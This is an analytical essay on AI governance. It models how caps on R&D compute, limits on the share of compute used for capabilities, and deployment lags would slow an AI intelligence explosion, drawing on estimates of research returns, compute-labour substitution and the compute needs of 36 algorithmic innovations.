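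A developer left with a tenth of its R&D compute could therefore put half of what remains into final training. Compute for final training would then fall by a factor of 2 instead of 10, while compute for everything else would fall by a factor of 18. If $\beta$ is 1 and research responds to compute as in the table, progress would be 2.5 times slower instead of 5. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and research responds more strongly, with a tenfold cut dividing research effort by 5, progress would be 4.8 times slower instead of 6.3. Developers could make a similar shift today and evidently don't, which suggests that the formula undervalues experiments and that the shift would reduce the slowdown by less than these figures imply.

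The essay recommends a hard cap on a developer's total R&D compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs to make evasion harder. It argues that a limit on training runs alone would not directly control how fast algorithms improve. The formula supports this argument only when returns to software research are high, which means $\beta$ is low. With $m$ at 2.5 and $\beta$ at 1, a tenfold cut in training compute alone slows progress by a factor of 3.2, while the same cut in compute for experiments and AI researchers alone slows it by 1.6. The cut in research compute has the larger effect only if $\beta$ is below about 0.4. A software intelligence explosion is also most likely when $\beta$ is low, so the case for limiting all R&D compute is strongest in the scenarios the proposal is meant to prevent.

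### Capping the share used for capabilities

A government can produce a level cut by limiting what developers use their chips for, without removing any. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed requiring American developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities.

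Developers would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't need to separate safety work from capabilities work, which is often impossible. A developer that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

The group modelled the rule as starting when developers reach the AC. It assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the developer effectively has 10% for capabilities. The size of the cut depends on the share developers use now. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, so dropping to 10% would be a 6.4-fold cut.

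With $\beta$ at 1 and $m$ at 2.5 for a tenfold cut, the slowdown factor is roughly the size of the cut raised to the power of 0.7, so a 6.4-fold cut makes progress 3.7 times slower. Without the leak of five percentage points from safety research into capabilities, the cut would be almost 13-fold and progress would be six times slower.

Other leaks are possible. A developer could serve a "customer" that generates training data and sells it back, or train on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both. Larsen and Dean would count any compute that advances capabilities as capabilities R&D, even if it also advances safety, and would have independent auditors check each developer's figures.

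Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a looser rule, a 15% cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The formula gives a similar delay. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% slows progress by a factor of 2.8. According to *AI Takeoff*, by the forum user ronbodkin (2026), AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is July 2027. The six months of progress between January and July 2027 would then take about 17 months, a delay of 11 months.

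If that milestone is further away, the cap has more time to slow progress. In ronbodkin's own model, AI is slower to learn which research results will prove useful in practice, and the milestone arrives in February 2029. But the slowdown factor wouldn't stay at 2.8 for that long, because a cap on R&D's share of compute lets R&D compute grow along with the developer's total.

Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments and companies to use the year to set up a more durable policy.

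Requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research delays new capabilities only if that compute comes from capabilities R&D. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a developer can take it from customers instead, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If the developer does much of this safety research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

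With these numbers, the delay itself adds almost nothing to safety. But the model's regulator limits both the services that customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed, so the result is weak evidence about a policy that could slow AI by several years.

### Where in the takeoff the added time falls

AI Futures Project found that a constant cap on R&D compute adds time mostly at relatively low capability levels, which the group calls "the opposite of what we want". Extra time is most useful late in the takeoff, when risk is higher and more capable AI could also do more of the safety research.

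This pattern would appear even if the cap slowed every stage by the same factor, because an accelerating takeoff spends most of its time in the early stages. Suppose a takeoff has four equal steps in capability, each taking half as long as the one before. The table shows the effect of making every step four times slower. Its last column uses the power of 0.7 to estimate the capabilities share, starting from 64%, that would make every step last eight months.

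| Step | Months without restriction | Months at a quarter of the speed | Months added | Capabilities share for an eight-month step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 24 | 64% |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 24% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3% |

The first step accounts for 24 of the 45 added months and the last for three. The takeoff lasts much longer but accelerates just as sharply relative to its length. To smooth it out, a government would have to keep tightening the cap, from allowing full compute in the first step to allowing about 3% of it in the last.

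A real cap would probably concentrate the delay even more in the early steps, because the rate of progress drops by the full size of the cut at first and then partly recovers.

According to AI Futures Project's modelling, starting the allocation rule before the AC delays the AC more but lengthens the takeoff less than waiting until developers reach the AC. A government that waits may act too late, though, since people may not agree that developers have reached the AC until AI is well past it.

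Another AI Futures Project proposal would restrict developers to doing research with AI models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Progress would be faster than under the allocation rule at low capability levels and slower at high ones. This is because a nine-month-old model is not much worse than a new one early on, but is far worse during a fast takeoff.

A short lag delays superintelligence much less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this in AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has committed to delays it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep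 using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (posting as elifland and romeo) consider caps about as good as lags, or slightly better. Leaving political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more effect in the long term.

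## Can research labour replace missing compute?

A developer short of chips could try to compensate with the labour of enormous numbers of AI researchers. If that labour can replace the experiments the developer lacks the compute to run, a compute limit only delays very fast progress. Otherwise, it limits how fast progress can go.

The outcome depends largely on two numbers, $r$ and $\rho$. The returns to software research, $r$, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Recent central estimates of $r$ are mostly a little above 1, the threshold for self-accelerating progress. The second number, $\rho$, measures how easily labour replaces compute, and estimates of it range from easy substitution to none.

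### Why progress accelerates when r is above 1

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a hypothetical developer to show why 1 is the dividing line. The developer's chips can run only one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

Suppose the next doubling of software efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this extrapolation implies that software would become infinitely efficient after eight months.

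In general, each doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers do it. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long as the previous one. The ratio is 1.35 if $r$ is 0.7, and 0.63 if $r$ is 3. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings (a 32-fold gain) take ten months in the slow case and ten weeks in the fast one. Even the slow case is fast at first, since Eth and Davidson think a gain of that size is roughly comparable to what leading AI systems now achieve in a year with growing compute.

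As in the Full Takeoff Model, a growth stop at this stage can't prevent the acceleration if $r$ stays above 1 without compute growth.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collect the following central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
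|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Logic solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson put little trust in the last figure, which is a 28% yearly improvement in algorithms divided by 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science degrees. They consider computer vision the most relevant field, but its estimate covers only training efficiency, so they raise it to allow for more capable AI and for improvements made after training. Their best guess is 1 to 4.

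*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the same computer vision estimate and adjusts it step by step.

| Consideration | $r$ after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve AI after training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
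| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The two adjustments that lower the figure from 4 to 1.7 apply because compute stops growing. Without them, the same arithmetic would give about 2.8 instead of 1.2, so even researchers who think an explosion is likely expect frozen compute to cut the returns by more than half. The second adjustment is based on a comparison of two studies of image classifiers, one of which found that efficiency doubled every 16 months and the other every nine. Epoch AI points out that gains in language models may also depend on scale, which would make them a poor guide to what would happen if compute were frozen.

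Davidson and Houlden give $r$ a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance of exceeding 1. They then simulate, with compute held constant, what happens after AI can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately becomes 8 times faster in the median case (range 2 to 32), and software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits.

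| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

A growth stop at that point would thus probably leave AI progressing at least three times as fast as it has recently, for a year or so. A level cut would do more. In Davidson and Houlden's median formula, the speed of software progress varies with experiment compute to the power of 0.5 and with the number of AI researchers to the power of 0.3. Cutting both tenfold slows software by a factor of 6.3, which reduces the initial speed-up from 8 to about 1.3. Every later stage takes 6.3 times as long too. (The similar factor of six for a tenfold cut in the AI Futures Model also counts the effect of smaller training runs.)

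A newer estimate puts $r$ almost exactly at the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, in the usual models, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. His model requires both efficiency gains, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers, and capability gains, so that the tasks only humans can do stop holding research back.

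Efficiency has grown about 2.5x a year and research staff about 2.4x, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Capability returns, which Tadepalli derives from METR's time horizons, are 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though he warns against treating that share as the probability of an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produce an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

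Neither of Tadepalli's conditions depends on the size of the compute stock, so in his model a one-off cut could delay an explosion but never prevent it. However, the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the possibility that research stalls for lack of compute for experiments, which is the main reason to expect a compute limit to have a larger effect.

### The ceiling on research speed

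Economists often describe substitution between two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies it to AI research:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is human and AI research labour, all relative to today's levels. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5 if both inputs count equally. When $\rho$ is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. As labour grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ then shrinks to zero and the speed approaches a ceiling:

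$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho} K$$

With equal weights, unlimited labour makes research at most 32 times faster than today if $\rho$ is −0.2, and at most 4 times faster if $\rho$ is −0.5. These ceilings are proportional to experiment compute, $K$, so a tenfold cut lowers them to 3.2 and 0.4 times today's speed. With $\rho$ at −0.5, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers would then make slower progress than today's developers do.

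The table gives research speeds from this formula, with today's speed as 1. The value 0.61 comes from one of the estimates discussed below.

| $\rho$ | 10x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour | 1,000x labour, a tenth of the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling | 10 |
| 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling | 324 |

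With a thousand times today's research labour, the compute cut slows research almost tenfold if $\rho$ is −0.5, but by only about 2% if $\rho$ is 0.61.

This comparison assumes that the developer keeps all its labour. AI researchers also run on chips, and if a cut removes nine tenths of the AI researchers and nine tenths of the experiments, the formula gives a tenth of the original speed for every value of $\rho$. Easy substitution therefore protects a developer best when the cut falls only on experiments or when people still do most of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* also treats training compute as a possible bottleneck, separate from the compute for experiments and for AI researchers.

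### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Most estimates of $\rho$ come from other industries. According to Davidson, they range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI has used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a $\rho$ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6, to argue that any software explosion would soon run short of compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute between compute and research labour, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It infers this from how companies respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy many more chips per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$,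 measures the strength of this response. Values above 1 indicate that compute and labour are substitutes, and values below 1 indicate that they are complements.

Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 (a $\rho$ of 0.61) when they measured compute in operations, which implies that labour replaces compute easily. They then divided research compute by training compute to get the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

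The answers differ because, relative to wages, the price of an operation fell sharply while the price of a frontier experiment rose, since training runs grew so quickly. Meanwhile, companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. That growing share suggests they were substituting compute for labour if compute is priced per operation, but that they had no alternative to compute if it is priced per frontier experiment.

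The data are too weak to decide between the versions. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The version with plain operations has better data, but controlling for the size of training runs changed the elasticity, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

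If the frontier version is right, a growth stop would almost certainly rule out a software intelligence explosion. An explosion could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could cause one without AI. A level cut that reduced compute for experiments and training runs by the same factor would leave the number of frontier experiments unchanged, so research would continue at full speed, although the resulting models would be trained with less compute. To slow research, a government would have to cut compute for experiments by a larger factor than compute for training runs.

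### Would experiments really hold AI researchers back?

Davidson thinks $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 in AI research. He points out that economists typically estimate it from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover only additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making everyone at a company as good as its best employee would speed up AI progress sixfold.

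Estimates over longer periods tend to put $\rho$ closer to zero, possibly because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Reorganising a factory can take years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Extrapolation is also a problem for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) notes that economists designed the research law for economies where inputs grow by a few percent a year. The law sets no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts almost instant progress after a sudden large increase in the number of AI researchers. In reality, experiments take time to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

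Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, because abundant labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, catch bugs before runs start and stop failing runs early. Much of this has no equivalent in a factory. But he bases this view on conversations with AI researchers and his own judgement, and he accepts that a sceptic could still believe the ceiling is low.

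His argument about the number of experiments matters more for compute limits. If software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If those experiments are informative enough, the ceiling rises as software becomes more efficient, and a tenfold cut in compute lowers it only until software is ten times more efficient.

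Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the frontier count, and that better software doesn't increase the number of those that can be run. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the dispute depends on whether the most important advances need a lot of compute to demonstrate.

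When $\rho$ is 0, there is no ceiling, but adding labour alone still brings only part of the return from adding both labour and compute, because research effort is a product of powers of the two. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend 59% to 75% of their research money on compute, and use this share as compute's weight. That leaves labour a weight of about a third, so they divide their estimates of $r$ by three. All of the estimates then fall below 1. The one for language models, for example, drops from 1.89 to 0.63.

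This objection is harder for Davidson to answer because it accepts the value of $\rho$ that he used in his own forecasts. It depends on the weight given to compute, which is only as reliable as the spending guess and the assumption that companies divide their money efficiently in a competitive market. Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller adjustment for the end of growth in experiment compute, reducing $r$ from 4 to 3. Reasonable choices about this adjustment can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

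Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year, despite any shortage of experiments.

### What AI labour contributes now

Developers can already see the early part of this substitution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their ability varies a lot between tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for running finished models. People remain central to the work, so human labour still limits how quickly research can speed up.

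AI labour also uses a lot of compute. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used \$2,400 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest users used \$23,000 worth. A cut in total compute would therefore also take away some of the labour that is supposed to make up for the cut.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the faster progress.

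Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates how much extra research labour would explain the doubling in the pace of AI progress. Training compute accounts for part of this progress and hasn't sped up, so software must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. With $\rho$ at 0 and equal weights on labour and compute, that would require 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because AI has already helped to find the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

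These figures fit weak and strong bottlenecks almost equally well. In the CES formula, ten times more labour makes research 2.3 times faster if $\rho$ is −0.5 and 3.2 times faster if it is 0. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. With a thousand times more labour, research is 3.8 times faster if $\rho$ is −0.5 and 32 times faster if it is 0. The ceiling may therefore become visible in the pace of research only after AI has taken over most of the work, when a growth stop would have less time to take effect.

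### What a limit achieves in each case

The table below combines the two uncertainties for a developer whose compute has stopped growing and whose research is fully automated by AI. The times are for a 32-fold gain in software efficiency, where the first doubling takes a month at full compute.

Where labour replaces compute easily, research effort grows with the number of AI researchers. Where it doesn't, effort is already at its ceiling, and each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as long as the last. A tenfold cut in compute makes research ten times slower in all four cases. The times are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the calculation keeps $r$ constant and ignores duplicated work among AI researchers. Accounting for duplicated work would reduce the effect of the cut in the left-hand column.

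| | Labour replaces compute easily | Labour can't replace compute |
|---|---|---|
| **High returns ($r$ = 3)** | A growth stop doesn't prevent an explosion, and the gain takes 10 weeks. A tenfold cut stretches this to 2 years, but progress still accelerates. | A growth stop prevents acceleration, and the gain takes 8 months. A tenfold cut stretches this to 7 years. |
| **Low returns ($r$ = 0.7)** | Progress slows without further restrictions, and the gain takes 10 months. A tenfold cut stretches this to 8 years. | A growth stop soon makes progress very slow, and the gain takes 7 years. A tenfold cut stretches this to 69 years, which is close to a halt. |

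## How much compute do new algorithms need?

The estimates of $r$ and $\rho$ come mostly from spending records and long-run trends. Researchers have also studied how much compute individual algorithms took to develop and how much they save.

About half of the innovations in a sample of 36 took no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. But the few innovations that save the most compute save far more in a large training run than in a small one. Part of what forecasters count as software progress may therefore come from bigger training runs, and that part would end as soon as the runs stopped growing.

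### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Each appears in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open models with detailed technical reports.

For each innovation, Barnett read the paper that introduced it and estimated the total compute used to train all the models for that paper. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100s could repeat that work in about four hours. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations. Most of these are ways of spreading the same calculation over many chips, so their inventors needed a lot of hardware but only for short tests.

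A cap at GPT-2's training compute, roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, would have ruled out about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Newer innovations took much more compute, which that average doesn't show. If we exclude the nine innovations that took almost no compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.5x a year and the hardware used grew 2.1x a year. Both grew faster than the price of compute fell. Eight of the ten innovations from before 2020 fit under the GPT-2 cap, compared with none of the eight from 2024.

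The result for eight H100s is also weaker than it looks, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations. Those without figures include ten of the twelve that took more than $10^{22}$ FLOP. Eight H100s would need over a year to repeat the experiments behind DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each word.

### Compute-equivalent gains in small models

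An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{compute needed without the innovation}}{\text{compute needed with it}}$$

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from several known innovations. They trained GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one innovation at a time. If a model reached the plain version's final error in half the steps, the gain was 2. They also estimated gains using the papers that introduced the innovations. Josephson, a member of the team, described the work for Epoch AI.

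| Innovation | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters | Gain estimated from published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| Rotary embedding (encodes word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster |
| The three above together | 3.48 | 1.80 | |
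| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer pairs of words) | 0.52 | 0.96 | 4.8 to 7 |
| Mixture of experts | | | 7 to 11 |
| Transformer | | | 20 to 50 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three innovations compute-independent, because they help at every scale, and the last four compute-dependent, because they help mainly in large models. The biggest gains are all in the compute-dependent group. Josephson estimates that this group accounts for "perhaps ~99%" of the total historical gain.

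The experiments support a weaker conclusion. The team didn't test the transformer or mixture of experts, so the evidence that the largest gains need scale comes from other papers. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations also fell by almost half in a model only about twice as large. The published gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model must be wrong, because sparse attention reached a lower error than the plain version, which by the team's definition means a gain of at least 1.

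### Does 90% of algorithmic progress depend on scale?

People who argue about compute limits often say that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on compute. The likely source is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. The figure is accurate, but it is narrower than this claim suggests.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach's team replaced the newer parts of a very small modern transformer with older ones. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Making four of the changes together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects would give 3.43.

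The team then trained transformers of different sizes, along with LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. A model's prediction error falls towards a minimum, 1.9 in these experiments, as training compute $C$ grows. The team fitted the error above that minimum as

$$86.2\,C^{-0.093} \text{ (transformer)} \qquad 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \text{ (LSTM)}$$

Setting the two equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute $C$. The ratio grows as $C^{0.39}$, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage is about 6x at $10^{15}$ FLOP and about 3,360x when extrapolated to a 2023 frontier run of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues break down the 3,360x as follows.

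| Source | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |

The first two depend on scale and together make up 88%. At the 2025 frontier the share is 91%, and the ICML summary gives it as "close to 90%". These figures describe pre-training efficiency on a log scale, relative to the methods of 2012, not the share of ideas that researchers needed large computers to discover.

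The LSTM experiments stopped at around $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the estimate has to be extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 frontier. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can put the total gain anywhere between 485x and 35,860x, even if the curves still match the measurements at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The scale-dependent share of the gain varies less, staying between about 85% and 91% when the scale-independent part is held at 2.6x. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains, using a statistical model that didn't let its advantage grow with scale.

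Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the share may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts with a fixed 2x gain, but two other studies found gains of 7x and 20x that kept growing with compute.

### What newer tests have found

None of the 2026 studies described here repeats the comparison of LSTMs and transformers at a larger scale, which would be the most important replication. But they test a related prediction, that software improves slowly if training compute stays the same.

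Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while better text cut it by a factor of 12. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57x a year.

Another comparison uses nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2 and costs 600 times less to train. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6x of this reduction. The remaining 100x works out to 1.9x a year over seven years. Byrnes warns that he is not an expert on training language models.

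Forethought does a similar calculation with an early version of the MIT results. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled every 7 months along the path that frontier developers took, but only every 13 months at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP. Almost all of the progress at constant compute came from the transformer.

These rates matter for caps on single training runs, because better software gradually makes up for a smaller run.

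| Estimate | Software growth per year | Years to make up for ten times less training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, trend across published models | 3x | 2.1 |
| Byrnes, cost of matching GPT-2 | 1.9x | 3.5 |
| Forethought, at $10^{18}$ FLOP | 1.9x | 3.6 |
| Patel and Han, up to $10^{19}$ FLOP | 1.57x | 5.1 |

If the lower estimates are right, a training cap stays effective for roughly twice as long as the usual figure of 3x a year implies. Forethought concludes that a strict cap would depend less on banning algorithmic research than the cap's supporters have assumed. However, the lower estimates all come from very small models, so they would not capture algorithms that help only in large ones.

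*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the gains at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute. It finds that algorithms shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5, about a fifth of the two combined on a log scale. But the compute needed for a given ability also differs by up to 61x between developers, so some may have private methods that save more compute than all the shared progress.

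### Inventing an algorithm, checking it and using it

Barnett's results and the MIT results are compatible because developers need different amounts of compute to invent an algorithm, test whether it works at scale, and benefit from it.

Inventing the transformer took 50 times less compute than the GPT-2 cap would have allowed, and the first transformers already beat rival translation systems that had used 20 to 50 times more training compute. A cap on research compute would not have prevented the discovery. But most of the benefit came later, when developers trained larger transformers, and a cap on training runs would have prevented that.

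Researchers at DeepMind used about $10^{23}$ FLOP to find the better balance between model size and training text, because they had to train many models of different sizes. By Forethought's account, using this balance makes almost no difference at $10^{20}$ FLOP but reduces the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of ten or more. Researchers working under the GPT-2 cap couldn't have made this discovery and would have gained little from it.

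Small experiments can underestimate or overestimate how well an algorithm works at scale. Sparse attention looked harmful in the 50-million-parameter model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Davidson points out that algorithms kept improving while frontier-sized experiments became scarcer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading developer now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to spot an algorithm that will work at scale. If so, testing a new algorithm takes much more compute than the GPT-2 cap allows but much less than a frontier training run.

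Barnett's catalogue counts only the experiments in the final paper for each successful idea, so it also leaves out failed ideas, and developers may try many of those. If counting failures multiplied the compute for every innovation by ten, the number that fit under the GPT-2 cap would fall only from 21 to 15, partly because nine of the innovations took almost no operations. Researchers short of compute would also use less of it by running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones sooner.

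DeepSeek is the closest thing to a real test of restricting compute. It trained DeepSeek-V3 under American export controls, using about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and got similar or better results. But the methods that saved chips on the final training run had needed a lot of compute to work out. Three of DeepSeek's innovations in the catalogue each took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to develop.

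### What this means for the software term

In the research law, a compute cut reduces research effort $R$, but the catalogue is weak evidence about how much it would do so for a leading developer. Barnett projects that the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. OpenAI already has about 1.7 million H100e, enough for 1,700 such projects at once, and a tenfold cut would leave enough for 170. OpenAI could still run a typical project after the cut, but it could run far fewer of them, and the catalogue doesn't measure how much that would slow progress. The catalogue is better evidence about small research groups, which could keep finding some useful algorithms under a limit aimed at large clusters.

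Gundlach's results bear on the other equation, $E = C \times S$. If software efficiency depends on the size of the training run, part of the growth in $S$ stops on the day that $C$ stops growing, before research slows at all. Take the example from the start, where compute grows 4x a year (0.6 orders of magnitude) and software 2.5x (0.4). With the exponent of 0.39, growth in compute produces

$$0.39 \times 0.6 \approx 0.23$$

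of the 0.4 orders of magnitude credited to software. After a freeze only 0.17 would remain, and progress would be six times slower instead of 2.5. Forethought's two doubling times imply a factor of 4.6. These figures give some support to the case in that example where software growth halves.

The correction is this large only if the 2.5x rate measures progress against methods older than the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all against ordinary transformers. If the 2.5x comes entirely from improvements made since the transformer that work at any scale, the original slowdown factor of 2.5 stands. Epoch AI notes that AI improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone and suggests that better data caused much of the improvement.

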